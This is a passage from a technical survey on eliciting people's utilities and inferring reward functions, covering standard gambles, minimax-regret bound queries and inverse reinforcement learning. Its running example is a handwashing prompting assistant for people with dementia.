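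A problem specific to time trade-offs is that the utilities can change with the time horizon. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, had members of the British public value three states of osteoarthritis, first over ten years and then over the time they expected to live. The utilities tended to be lower with the longer, personal horizon. If a year in a given state had a fixed value, the horizon would make no difference.

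The wording of a question also affects the answer. Boutilier recounts an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 people dying or a one-in-three chance of nobody dying, 78% chose the gamble. An interviewer who asks about "unfinished washes" may therefore get a different h from one who asks about "finished washes". The two time trade-off studies above differ in a similar way, since participants in one were offered a shorter healthy life and participants in the other were asked how many years they would give up.

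Irrelevant numbers can also shift an answer. In another experiment that Boutilier describes, business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security number before bidding for wine and chocolate. Those with digits above 50 bid 60 to 120% more than the others. An interviewer who starts a standard gamble at 90% may elicit a higher utility than one who starts at 10%, so it makes sense to approach the point of indifference from both sides.

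Some people refuse any gamble in which they might die. If death is the worst outcome, their point of indifference is p = 1, so migraine and blindness both get the same utility as full health. Taken literally, this violates the continuity axiom. But the same people probably cross busy roads to buy painkillers, so it is more likely that they would accept a very small risk of death and refuse only the larger ones an interviewer offers. Time trade-offs can also miss small sacrifices. In the coeliac study, the smallest amount of life that patients could trade was six months, so a patient willing to give up only two months could not say so. The handwashing gamble avoids refusals over the risk of death because its worst outcome is an unfinished wash.

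### A repair that does not rely on probabilities

The first method in Wakker and Deneffe's experiment was their own, the *tradeoff method*. Participants imagined having one of two diseases without knowing which. With the common operation, they would live 5 years if they had disease 1 and 6 years if they had disease 2. With the new operation, they would live only 2 years if they had disease 1, but longer if they had disease 2. They stated how many years, x₁, the new operation would have to give them if they had disease 2 to make the two operations equally good.

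The interviewer then replaced the 6 years with x₁ and asked again, which gave x₂. If q is the weight that the person puts on having disease 2, the two answers mean that

q[u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − q)[u(5) − u(2)]

q[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − q)[u(5) − u(2)]

The right-hand sides are the same, so the step from 6 to x₁ is worth as much as the step from x₁ to x₂. The weight q cancels out as long as the person uses the same weight in both questions, so it need not equal the true probability and the interviewer need not know it. Wakker and Deneffe show that the result also holds under cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people distort probabilities, provided that the two reference outcomes (here 2 and 5 years) are both below or both above the range of interest.

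The method takes more questions, and comparing two gambles is harder than comparing a gamble with a certainty. Each answer also feeds into the next question. The 54 participants were students and doctors who all knew about probabilities. One could not answer, five gave answers suggesting they had misunderstood, and three left questions blank. Wakker and Deneffe dropped four more because no survival time within the permitted range would have made them indifferent in the last question, which left 41. The tradeoff questions always came first, so question order may explain some of the gap between the methods.

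The tradeoff method is also hard to apply to the prompting assistant, because it needs an outcome that the interviewer can adjust in small steps, such as years or money, and a handover cannot be adjusted that way. A partial remedy, which Wakker and Deneffe credit to McCord and de Neufville, is to make both options risky. The interviewer could ask the person to compare a 50% chance of a handover with a chance q of unaided completion, with no completion otherwise in both cases. If the person is indifferent at q = 30%, then 0.5h = 0.3 × 100, so h = 60 again. Making both options uncertain removes the main source of exaggeration, but the answer still depends on the person taking 50% and 30% at face value.

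### Stated utilities and actual choices

Agreement between two kinds of question would not prove that either predicts what people do. In prenatal testing, a pregnant woman can have amniocentesis, which samples the fluid around the fetus, or chorionic villus sampling, which takes tissue from the placenta earlier in pregnancy. Verp and Heckerling (1995), in *Use of Decision-Analysis to Evaluate Patients Choices of Diagnostic Prenatal Test*, compared the actual choices of three women with the results of decision models that used the women's own preferences.

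In a later, larger study, *Patient or Physician Preferences for Decision Analysis*, Heckerling, Verp and Albert (1999) had patients and their physicians rate written descriptions of the possible outcomes on a linear scale. They put each set of ratings into a model that recommended one of the tests. Patients' actual choices were clearly associated with the recommendations based on their own ratings (odds ratio 4.44, 95% confidence interval 2.53 to 7.78, where 1 means no association). The odds ratio for recommendations based on the physicians' ratings was 1.60, with an interval of 0.79 to 3.26 that includes 1. The two sets of recommendations agreed little more often than they would by chance.

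So even ratings, the method with the weakest theoretical basis, contained information about individual patients that their physicians' ratings lacked. The result also held when Heckerling and colleagues changed the probabilities in the model or replaced expected utility with other decision rules. But they measured preferences after the women were referred for testing. A woman who already leaned towards one test may have rated the outcomes to match, in which case her ratings would reflect her choice instead of predicting it. Heckerling and colleagues call for studies that measure preferences beforehand.

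### The case for asking

Direct questions can cover outcomes that nobody has yet been able to choose between. Kuppermann, Feeny and colleagues (1999), in *Preferences of women facing a prenatal diagnostic choice*, asked women about losing a pregnancy, and the average utilities were 0.91 to 0.93 if they later gave birth to another child and 0.84 to 0.86 if they did not. Women do not get to choose between those two futures, so researchers could not measure the difference directly from records of which test women chose. Designers of a new assistant have a similar problem, because no resident has chosen between its prompts and a caregiver's help before it exists.

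Asking for utilities also requires no theory of how the person behaves. When a resident ignores a prompt to use the soap, an observer has to infer whether she disliked the prompt, misheard it or forgot what soap is for. A standard gamble avoids that inference and also separates preferences from predictions. The caregivers who wanted COACH to allow more time may have thought early prompts were unpleasant or just unnecessary, but an interviewer who specifies how each session will end rules out the second explanation.

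The interviewer needs a theory of how people answer, and the experiments above give good reason to doubt the usual one. But the interviewer can test an answer immediately by asking for the same utility in a different way. If a caregiver's answers imply h = 60 in one gamble and h = 80 in another, the interviewer can show the caregiver both values and ask which one they stand by.

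## Asking only what the decision needs

A full set of utilities takes a long time to collect. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, put the pace of interviews about prenatal testing at around ten outcomes an hour. A model with 108 outcomes would therefore take almost eleven hours per patient. But designers need utilities only to choose a policy, and many of the utilities don't affect the choice. In the running example, "Hand over early" is the best of the three policies for anyone whose h is at least 50 and whose c is at least 1. Once designers know that both conditions hold, they don't need to find out whether h is 60 or 90.

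Boutilier (2009) describes a general procedure in which a program records information about the person's utilities, asks a question, updates the record, and repeats until the record is good enough to recommend something. If the record holds probabilities, the program usually stops when the expected loss from its recommendation is small. If the record holds only the utilities that remain possible, the program aims for a small loss even in the worst case.

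### Matching a new patient to earlier ones

If many patients have already given full interviews, a new patient may only need to show which of them she resembles. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998) tried this in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, with a model of the choice between amniocentesis, chorionic villus sampling and no test. The model has 22 outcomes and allows 18 policies, such as having one test and then the other if the first is positive. The utility functions came from 70 earlier interviews, 55 of them complete.

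The method first groups women who would do well with the same policy. The distance between two women is the average of the utility losses they would have if each followed the other's best policy. Comparing their utilities directly would be misleading. For example, miscarriage is much rarer than a healthy birth, so two women can disagree sharply about how bad it is and still do best with the same policy.

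The program then builds a tree of yes-or-no questions that sorts women into the groups. Some ask whether one outcome is better than another, and others whether an outcome is better than a fixed gamble. A new patient answers the questions along one branch and receives the policy that suits a representative member of her group.

Of the 18 policies, only four were best for anyone in the database, and they were the same four at every age. Sorting a teenage patient took at most six questions and sorting a 45-year-old at most five, whereas in a full interview the patient would value 22 outcomes. A teenager is so unlikely to have a child with Down's syndrome that only an extreme view of that outcome would justify a test, so her tree begins with a question about it. The tree for 45-year-olds depends more on attitudes to miscarriage and abortion.

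This approach doesn't require utilities to be additive, which is an advantage here because most women would want to be able to conceive again after a miscarriage, but Chajewska and colleagues point out that nobody can assume the same after a healthy birth. But the method assumes that new patients resemble the women in the database, and it sets no limit on how much a badly matched patient could lose. Its recommendations were also less accurate for 45-year-olds, for whom small differences in utility more often change the best policy.

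### Choosing the question with the greatest expected benefit

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, use the earlier patients differently. They estimate a probability distribution over utility functions, treat it as the starting belief about each new patient, and repeat four steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest expected utility, averaged over the current belief.
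2. Estimate its expected loss, by drawing many utility functions from the belief and calculating how far the policy falls short of the best one for each.
3. Stop if that loss is below a chosen limit.
4. Otherwise ask the question with the highest value of information, and update the belief.

The value of a question is the improvement it can be expected to bring to the decision:

P(yes) × EU(best policy after yes) + P(no) × EU(best policy after no) − EU(best policy now)

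Suppose the designers of the prompting assistant consider every combination of h between 0 and 100 and c between 0 and 10 equally likely. The averages are h = 50 and c = 5, which give "Prompt often" a value of 50, "Wait first" 55 and "Hand over early" 70. Some people would do better with another policy, but the average loss from "Hand over early" over all the combinations is 2.0. Designers who would accept an expected loss of 3 could therefore choose it without asking any questions.

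If they do want to ask something, "Is h at least 50?" is worth nothing because neither answer changes the policy. Even after a no, h averages 25 and "Hand over early" still leads "Wait first" by 57.5 to 55. "Is h at least 20?" is better. There is a 20% chance of a no, after which h averages 10 and switching to "Wait first" gains 5 points, so the question is worth 0.20 × 5 = 1 point. The person in the example has an h of 60 and would answer yes, which reduces the expected loss from 2.0 to 0.7.

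The threshold of 20 is where "Hand over early" and "Wait first" tie when c has its average value. Chajewska, Koller and Parr prove that the most valuable threshold always lies at such a tie if the utilities vary independently. The program therefore needs to check only a short list of thresholds for each outcome.

Choosing one question at a time ignores what later questions could add, as Boutilier points out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002). "Is h at least 50?" and "Is c at least 3.5?" are both worthless alone, because "Hand over early" remains the best choice after any single answer. But if both answers are no, "Prompt often" beats it by 8.75 points on average. This has a probability of 17.5%, so the pair is worth about 1.5 points. Starting with "Is h at least 20?" and then choosing the best follow-up is worth only 1.3 points. Boutilier instead treats the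 interview as a sequential decision problem, with questions as the actions, and plans several questions ahead.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr tested their one-at-a-time method on 51 women's utility functions, in a model with 108 outcomes. They estimated the starting belief from four-fifths of the women and simulated the other women's answers from their recorded utilities. The ranges in the table cover patients of different ages.

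| | Looser limit on expected loss | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The method needed far fewer questions than the 1998 method. Its average loss was similar to the 1998 method's with the looser limit and much lower with the stricter one. The program also tended to overestimate the remaining loss, so it rarely stopped too early.

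The largest losses are more worrying. Utility in this model runs from 0 for the death of the pregnant woman to 1 for a healthy birth. For the woman who lost 0.28, the recommendation was as bad as replacing a 28% chance of a healthy birth with a 28% chance of her own death. A limit on expected loss permits losses this large as long as such patients are rare.

### Limiting the worst case

Regan and Boutilier limit the loss for every reward function that is still possible, however unlikely it may be. Their criterion, minimax regret, has three parts. The *regret* of a policy π under a reward function r is how far it falls short of the best policy for r:

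regret(π, r) = max over π′ of [V(π′, r) − V(π, r)]

Here V(π, r) is the value of π when r is the true reward function. The *maximum regret* of π is its largest regret over the set R of reward functions still thought possible:

MR(π) = max over r in R of regret(π, r)

The recommended policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret, and that smallest value is called the *minimax regret*. If it is 5, no other policy can be more than 5 points better for this person, whichever reward function in R is the true one.

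In the running example, the designers first assume only that c is between 0 and 10 and h is between 0 and 100, so the possible pairs form a rectangle. A policy's regret is always largest at a corner because the policies' values are linear in c and h. The table gives each policy's regret at the four corners.

| True values | Prompt often | Wait first | Hand over early |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, h = 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
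| c = 10, h = 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| c = 0, h = 100 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| c = 10, h = 100 | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Maximum regret | 70 | 50 | 30 |

"Hand over early" has the smallest maximum regret. Its regret is largest for someone who doesn't mind prompts at all and finds a handover as bad as not finishing. That regret is 15 times the expected loss of 2.0 calculated above, so the designer's choice of criterion can determine whether the interview can stop or needs many more questions.

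An older criterion, maximin, picks the policy whose lowest possible value is highest. It ranks "Wait first" and "Hand over early" equally because both have a lowest value of 40, which occurs when c = 10 and h = 0. But "Hand over early" can be as much as 50 points better than "Wait first" and at most 20 points worse. Maximin doesn't account for this because it uses only each policy's lowest value, not whether another policy would have done better.

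Regan and Boutilier also allow policies that choose at random. Handing over early in 70% of sessions and prompting often in the rest would reduce the maximum regret from 30 to 21. The example excludes such policies because an assistant that changed its approach at random could confuse a person with dementia.

Real problems have too many corners and policies to check one by one. Regan and Boutilier instead start with a short list of reward functions and find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against it. They then search all of R for the reward function that gives this policy the most regret, and add it to the list. They repeat both steps until the search finds no reward function that gives the policy more regret than those already listed. The exact search is practical only for small problems, but with a faster approximation the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%.

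### Choosing a bound query

Regan and Boutilier shrink R by asking *bound queries* of the form "Is this reward at least b?" A bound query is equivalent to a standard gamble with fixed probabilities. To answer "Is h at least 50?", the person decides whether they would rather have a guaranteed handover than a coin toss between unaided completion and no completion. To answer "Is c at least 1?", they decide whether avoiding one prompt is worth a 1% risk of not finishing. Few people have a clear feeling for a 1% risk, so an interviewer could ask about a 6% risk to avoid six prompts instead.

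A yes to "Is h at least 50?" reduces the maximum regret of "Hand over early" from 30 to 5. "Prompt often" could still be slightly better if prompts burden the person very little. A yes to "Is c at least 1?" rules this out and reduces the maximum regret to 0. After these two answers, the designers know that "Hand over early" is the best of the three policies, even though they never learn that h is 60 and c is 4.

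Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing questions, both of which set b halfway between the current bounds. The simpler rule, *halve the largest gap*, asks about the reward with the widest range. The *current solution* rule first multiplies each range by how often the reward occurs under the recommended policy or under the rival policy that would cause the most regret, whichever count is larger. It does this because a wide range matters little if the reward never occurs under either policy.

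In the example, the recommended policy is "Hand over early" and the rival is "Prompt often". The range of h is 100, and "Hand over early" hands over in half of all sessions, which gives a score of 50. The range of c is only 10, but "Prompt often" uses six prompts, which gives 60. The current solution rule therefore begins with "Is c at least 5?" (no), followed by "Is h at least 50?" (yes) and "Is c at least 2.5?" (yes), which brings the maximum regret to 0. Halving the largest gap takes seven questions to reach 0, because the first four all narrow h, to between 56.25 and 62.5.

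### How many questions the tests needed

Regan and Boutilier first tested the rules on 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, giving 50 unknown rewards. A program answered the queries from a true reward function that the questioner could not see. With minimax regret and the current solution rule, the questioner needed fewer than 100 queries on average to find a provably optimal policy. The policy was already near-optimal after fewer than 50, but proving this took more queries.

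Locating each of the 50 rewards to within 1% of its range would take seven yes-or-no questions per reward, or 350 in total. Under the current solution rule, a hundred questions were enough, with none about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few. At the end, the remaining ranges added up to 68% of their original length. The other rule's questions reduced this to 16% but revealed less about which policy to choose.

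The saving was larger in the two-server problem, which had 900 rewards. Maximum regret was close to zero after 200 queries, which covered only 12% of the rewards on average. When the program chose policies by maximin instead, its queries covered 68%.

*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* applies the method to a model based on COACH. The simulated assistant guides someone through a task of 14 steps, with five levels of prompt and the option of calling a caregiver. Twelve numbers are unknown, including the reward for finishing and the penalties for delay and for each kind of prompt. Finding the optimal policy took about 60 bound queries, but about 12 were enough to reduce the upper limit on regret to 20% of its starting level. A caregiver could answer 12 of these questions about gambles in a single conversation, but 60 would be tiring.

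That result depended on using the time between questions. The program works from a shortlist of policies because comparing all of them would take too long. In the ten seconds or so that a person might take to answer, it removed policies that the answers so far had ruled out and added better candidates. With a fixed shortlist, it needed almost 35 queries to reach the 20% level and stalled soon afterwards without finding the optimal policy. In their study of additive rewards, which are sums of separate parts, Regan and Boutilier develop further rules for choosing questions and again test them on computing resources and assistive technology.

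No caregiver took part in the COACH simulation, so it shows how many correct answers the method needs but not whether people can give them. Regan and Boutilier also do not resolve the confusion between reward and value, so a caregiver might wrongly say yes to "Is standing at the sink worth at least 40?" The questions about h and c are safer because they describe how a session ends.

The same way of choosing questions works with other kinds of information. Zhang, Durfee and Singh use minimax regret to decide which questions an autonomous system should ask about side effects, meaning which features of its surroundings it may change while doing its job. In *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018), the user recommends an action and names the outcome they hope for. For example, a driver might tell a route planner to take a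 certain road to see the canyon. The planner can then infer that the driver values the view, and return to the faster road after passing the canyon.

### Wrong bounds, wrong answers and wrong models

A maximum regret of zero proves a policy optimal only if the starting bounds, the answers and the model of events are all correct.

Some people would rather leave their hands unwashed than have a caregiver called, which puts their h below 0 and outside the designers' starting range. For someone with h = −40 who doesn't mind prompts, "Hand over early" is worth 30 and "Prompt often" is worth 80. Choosing "Hand over early" therefore loses 50, although the designers calculated that the loss could not exceed 30. Wide starting bounds guard against this but require more questions.

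An error in the event counts can cause similar harm. Suppose that "Prompt often" really leads to unaided completion in 90% of sessions rather than 80%. For someone with h = 50 and c = 1, it is then worth 84, while "Hand over early" is worth 74. This person would lose 10 points per session by following the two answers that seemed enough to choose "Hand over early", and more questions about preferences would not reveal the mistake.

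Wrong answers are harder to rule out, because people make systematic errors with gambles. The person in the discussion of standard gambles has a true h of 25 and a c of 2, but exaggerates the value of a guaranteed handover and answers as if h were 53.5. They say yes to both questions, and the program reports a maximum regret of 0 for "Hand over early", although "Prompt often" would be 7.5 points better. The two answers are consistent with each other, so the program can't detect the error from them. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, notes more generally that standard elicitation can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, which describes choices under risk better than expected utility theory does.

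People are most likely to answer wrongly when the threshold in a question is close to their true utility. The thresholds that Chajewska, Koller and Parr's program chose were usually far from it, by an average of 0.41 on the first question, 0.21 on the second and 0.13 on the third, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated halving, by contrast, brings the threshold so close to the true value that by the eighth question about the same reward they differ by at most half a percent of the original range, and the answer may be little better than a guess. Regan and Boutilier let the person say "I'm not sure", which the program records as a reward close to the threshold, but they leave the handling of wrong answers to future work.

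A record of probabilities can allow for mistakes. If people answer such questions correctly nine times in ten, a yes to "Is h at least 50?" should leave a 10% probability that h is lower, assuming that both were equally likely beforehand. Later answers can then correct a wrong one, whereas a hard bound would permanently exclude the true value. Asking again also helps if the person misheard or was distracted, but not if they overvalue certainty, since they will do so every time. To address that, the interviewer can again make both options risky, testing h ≥ 50 by offering a choice between a 50% chance of a handover and a 25% chance of unaided completion.

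Designers can also keep asking questions after the maximum regret reaches zero, to find out how wrong an answer could be without changing the recommendation. In the example, a yes to "Is c at least 3?" means that "Hand over early" is the best policy for any h of 30 or more. The person with h = 60 and c = 4 would say yes, so the earlier answer about h could be wrong by 20 points without affecting the choice. The person who exaggerates has a c of 2 and would say no, so the designers would learn that their recommendation still depends heavily on the answer about h.

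## Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour

All the methods described so far ask people about imagined outcomes. But caregivers also make real decisions many times a day, such as whether to prompt someone now or give them longer, and each decision reflects how they weigh different outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to a policy, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain what people do. Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*.

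Designers don't need the true reward function if they only want an assistant to do as well as the caregivers. Abbeel and Ng's method finds a policy with nearly the same event counts as the expert's. Since value is a weighted sum of event counts, the two policies have nearly the same value whatever the expert's weights are. But an assistant does not have the same options as a caregiver. It can repeat a video without getting tired, but it can't turn off the tap. The designers need the weights to rank policies that no caregiver has followed.

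Economists infer preferences for the same reason. In an example from Rawat and Rust, Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data cannot show directly how people would respond to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, and used the estimates to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

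### The steps, from recordings to predictions

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what makes taxi drivers in Pittsburgh prefer one route to another. Their work followed six steps that would be much the same for a study of caregivers:

1. *Record situations and actions.* Location data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks covered more than 100,000 miles. The researchers divided the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, too circular or too noisy.
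2. *Estimate the transitions.* On a road network this is easy, because a given turn always leads to the same road. For handwashing, it means counting what happens after each prompt.
3. *Choose which events can carry reward.* The taxi study used 22, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns.
4. *Choose a response model.* Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers take better routes more often, but not always.
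5. *Fit the weights.* A program searches for the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable.
6. *Check the predictions on other behaviour.* The researchers fitted the weights to 20% of the remaining trips and used them to predict the other 80%.

On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% when drivers were assumed to take the fastest route. The fitted weights are easy to interpret. For example, each additional stretch of road counted as much as 1.4 seconds of driving, which makes routes through many short streets less attractive.

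Good predictions do not prove that the reward function is right. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that a designer can set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often people take it. The usual response model then reproduces their behaviour exactly, although this reward function only restates what they did. A harder test is to predict what people will do when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin, who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted the treatment group's behaviour.

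### If people always choose the best option

The simplest response model assumes that people never make mistakes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions are compatible with behaviour of this kind. Suppose that a person follows the policy π and that the reward depends only on the state. If π is optimal, no other action a can be better than π(s) in any state s:

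r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The immediate reward r(s) is the same on both sides and cancels out, as does the discount factor:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The chosen action must lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to. Checking one change of action at a time is enough, because if no single change helps in any state, no other policy is better.

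The values V are still unknown, but they depend on the rewards in a simple way. Write r and V as lists with one entry per state, and let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under the person's policy. Then V = r + γP_πV, and solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. If P_a is the corresponding table for always taking action a, the conditions become

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

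Each alternative action gives a set of inequalities, one for each state. Everything except r comes from the recordings, so the inequalities are linear in the rewards, like those from answers to bound queries. A problem with 90 states and 10 actions yields 810 of them.

In the running example, it is simpler to compare whole policies. Suppose that a caregiver could use any of the three policies and always waits first. "Wait first" must then be worth at least as much to the caregiver as each of the others:

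70 − 3c ≥ 80 − 6c, so c ≥ 10/3

70 − 3c ≥ 50 + 0.5h − c, so h ≤ 40 − 4c

Together these imply that h is at most 26.7. The designers started with h between 0 and 100 and c between 0 and 10. Without asking the caregiver anything, they have narrowed those ranges to the roughly 9% of combinations that satisfy both inequalities.

However, the second inequality follows only if the caregiver could have chosen to take over. If other duties made that impossible, the caregiver's behaviour still implies that c is at least 10/3 but does not constrain h. The patient's own values, h = 60 and c = 4, violate the second inequality, so a caregiver who chooses freely and always waits first either is not acting on the patient's preferences or has misjudged what each policy achieves.

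### Choosing among the reward functions that fit

A reward of zero in every state satisfies all of Ng and Russell's inequalities, because every policy then has a value of 0 and any behaviour is optimal. The running example rules out this solution by fixing unaided completion at 100 and no completion at 0, but this still leaves a region of possible values for h and c.

To pick one solution, Ng and Russell look for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In the running example, this means maximising the smaller of the two leads of "Wait first". The answer is h = 0 and c = 6, which makes "Wait first" worth 52 and each of the other policies 44. But h = 0 means that a handover is as bad as not finishing, and nothing the caregiver did shows this. The method sets h to 0 only because a lower h reduces the value of "Hand over early".

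In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir instead start with a *prior*, like the starting belief in Chajewska, Koller and Parr's interviews, and update it as they observe actions. If every combination of h and c in the starting ranges is equally likely at first, and the caregiver makes no mistakes, the updated averages are about h = 9 and c = 5.6. The designers also keep the full range of remaining possibilities, which shows how uncertain these averages are.

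Choosing the largest lead also requires assumptions about preferences. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's method gives the most probable reward function under a prior that puts most rewards close to zero. That prior might suit a problem in which only a few events matter, but it would be a poor guess for a caregiver who has many small reasons for waiting.

### If people choose the best option most of the time

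Real caregivers are not perfectly consistent. Suppose that in 100 similar sessions, a caregiver waits first in 60, prompts often in 20 and hands over early in 20. If the caregiver always chose the best option, all three policies would have to be equal in value, which happens only when c = 3.3 and h = 26.7. But equal values would not explain why waiting first is three times as common as either alternative.

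Softmax choice allows for this inconsistency. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing as usual. The probability that the person chooses a is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

The sum is over all actions a′ available in s. A smaller noise scale σ makes choices follow values more closely. A caregiver with h = 10 and c = 5 values "Wait first" at 55 and the other two policies at 50. With σ = 5, they wait first in 58% of sessions and choose each of the others in 21%. With σ = 1, they wait first in 99%.

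Over several steps, today's best action depends on what the person will do later, and those later choices are noisy too. The *soft Bellman equation* takes this into account:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

The first line has the usual form. Where an ordinary Bellman equation would use the value of the best action, the second line uses a slightly higher number, which approaches the best action's value as σ approaches zero. For the caregiver above with σ = 5, it is 57.8 instead of 55.

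To fit the weights w, a program calculates the *likelihood*, the probability of all the recorded actions given the states in which people took them:

L(w) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × π(a₃ | s₃) × …

The program tries some weights, solves the soft Bellman equation, calculates the likelihood, and adjusts the weights to increase it. Ziebart and colleagues show that the program can find the adjustment by comparing how often each kind of event occurred with how often the current weights predict it. The caregiver with 100 sessions used 3.2 prompts per session on average. If the current weights predict four, the program increases the penalty for prompts. At the best fit, the predicted and observed event counts match.

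For this caregiver, the observed proportions mean that the value of "Wait first" exceeds that of each alternative by 1.1 times the noise scale σ, since log(60/20) is about 1.1. If σ is 2, that gives c = 4.1 and h = 19. If σ is 5, it gives c = 5.2 and h = 8. Both pairs predict the 100 sessions equally well, because the caregiver's choices provide only two differences in value, which are too few to determine the three unknowns h, c and σ.

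Van der Laan and colleagues note that the noise scale and the reward scale can never be identified separately in this model, so researchers usually set σ to 1 and express rewards in units of noise. This doesn't affect how policies rank, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves their order. In the example, though, it would make the reward for unaided completion a third unknown. Observing the same caregiver in another kind of session, where the policies had different event counts, could supply the missing information.

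### Two explanations for the same formula

Economists and computer scientists both arrived at softmax choice, but they explain the randomness differently. The economist John Rust, who co-wrote the survey with Rawat, published an early version of the economists' explanation in 1987. It assumes that people always choose what is best for them, but know things that the observer does not. A caregiver may notice that someone looks tired, while the camera records only the position of their hands. The model represents what only the caregiver sees as a random bonus or penalty for each action, called a shock. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, averaging over them produces the softmax formula exactly.

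Many patterns of behaviour have the same event counts as the recorded trips, and some favour particular routes for no apparent reason. Ziebart and colleagues therefore chose the pattern with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the options. Under this pattern, routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The weights are those that make the pattern's event counts match the recorded ones.

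The 2008 method treated uncertain outcomes only approximately. Rawat and Rust explain that the method can make people look too willing to take risks, because it mixes the randomness of their choices with the randomness of what happens next. This hardly matters for taxi routes, but it would for handwashing, where the same prompt sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. A 2010 version by Ziebart and colleagues separates the two kinds of randomness and leads to the same soft Bellman equation as Rust's model.

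Ramachandran and Amir's response model also uses a softmax formula, but it treats the randomness as error. It assumes people judge each action as if they would behave perfectly afterwards, and then sometimes pick the wrong one. Its predictions can therefore differ from those of the 2008 entropy model. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Under the entropy model, drivers take each route a third of the time. Under the error model, they take the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, because they choose between two roads first and between two routes later. The difference was small in the taxi data, where the entropy model's predicted routes matched 78.8% of the distance and the error model's matched 77.3%.

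The explanation matters more when designers want to know whether an assistant would improve on the person it learned from. Take the caregiver who values "Wait first" at 55 and the alternatives at 50, with σ = 5, and who does something else in 42% of sessions. The same recordings fit two explanations. If the caregiver departs from waiting by mistake, their sessions are worth 52.9 on average, and an assistant that always waits first would gain 2.1 points. If they depart because they have noticed something the camera missed, their sessions are worth 57.8 on average, and the same assistant would lose 2.8 points.

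Designers could ask the caregiver about some of the exceptions. If the caregiver mentions signs of tiredness or distress, the designers should try to record those signs and add them to the state. This would also help with a weakness of Rust's model, which assumes that shocks are independent from one moment to the next. Someone who is tired when they reach the sink will probably still be tired when they dry their hands.

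### Fitting the weights without solving the problem repeatedly

Solving the soft Bellman equation even once can be slow, and a program that fits weights may have to solve it for hundreds of candidate sets of weights. The work for each step of the standard exact method grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the number of states makes each step take about eight times as long.

Rawat and Rust describe a shortcut that Hotz and Miller published in 1993. To evaluate an action, the program needs to know what the person will do afterwards. It normally works this out from the candidate weights, but the recordings already show what people do. The *two-step estimator* takes advantage of this:

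1. Estimate from the recordings how often people take each action in each state, and how likely each next state is. Use these estimates to calculate the event counts that follow each action if people continue to behave as they did.
2. Find the weights that best explain the choices, treating those event counts as fixed.

Suppose that prompting at the first hesitation leads to unaided completion in 80% of sessions, with four prompts in total, while waiting leads to it in 76%, with two prompts. If each prompt subtracts c points, prompting is worth 80 − 4c and waiting is worth 76 − 2c. If a caregiver waits 73% of the time, waiting must be worth about one noise scale (σ) more than prompting, because log(0.73/0.27) is about 1. With σ = 2, this means that 2c − 4 = 2, so c = 3.

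The full method adds a correction for the shocks that will influence later choices, and the program calculates this correction from the observed frequencies too. The example assumes the correction is the same for both options. When the reward is a weighted sum of K kinds of event, the program solves K + 1 sets of linear equations at the start and none while it searches for the weights.

The first step of this faster method, estimating how often people make each choice, is unreliable for situations they rarely encounter. If the recordings contain only four occasions when a resident put soap on dry hands, and the caregiver prompted on three of them, the caregiver's true rate of prompting might be anywhere from half the time to nearly always. Errors in these frequencies cause errors in the weights. Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced the problem by repeating the procedure, using the fitted weights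 to calculate better choice frequencies and then fitting the weights again. If the repetitions converge, they reach the same answer as the slower method, which solves the whole problem for each candidate set of weights.

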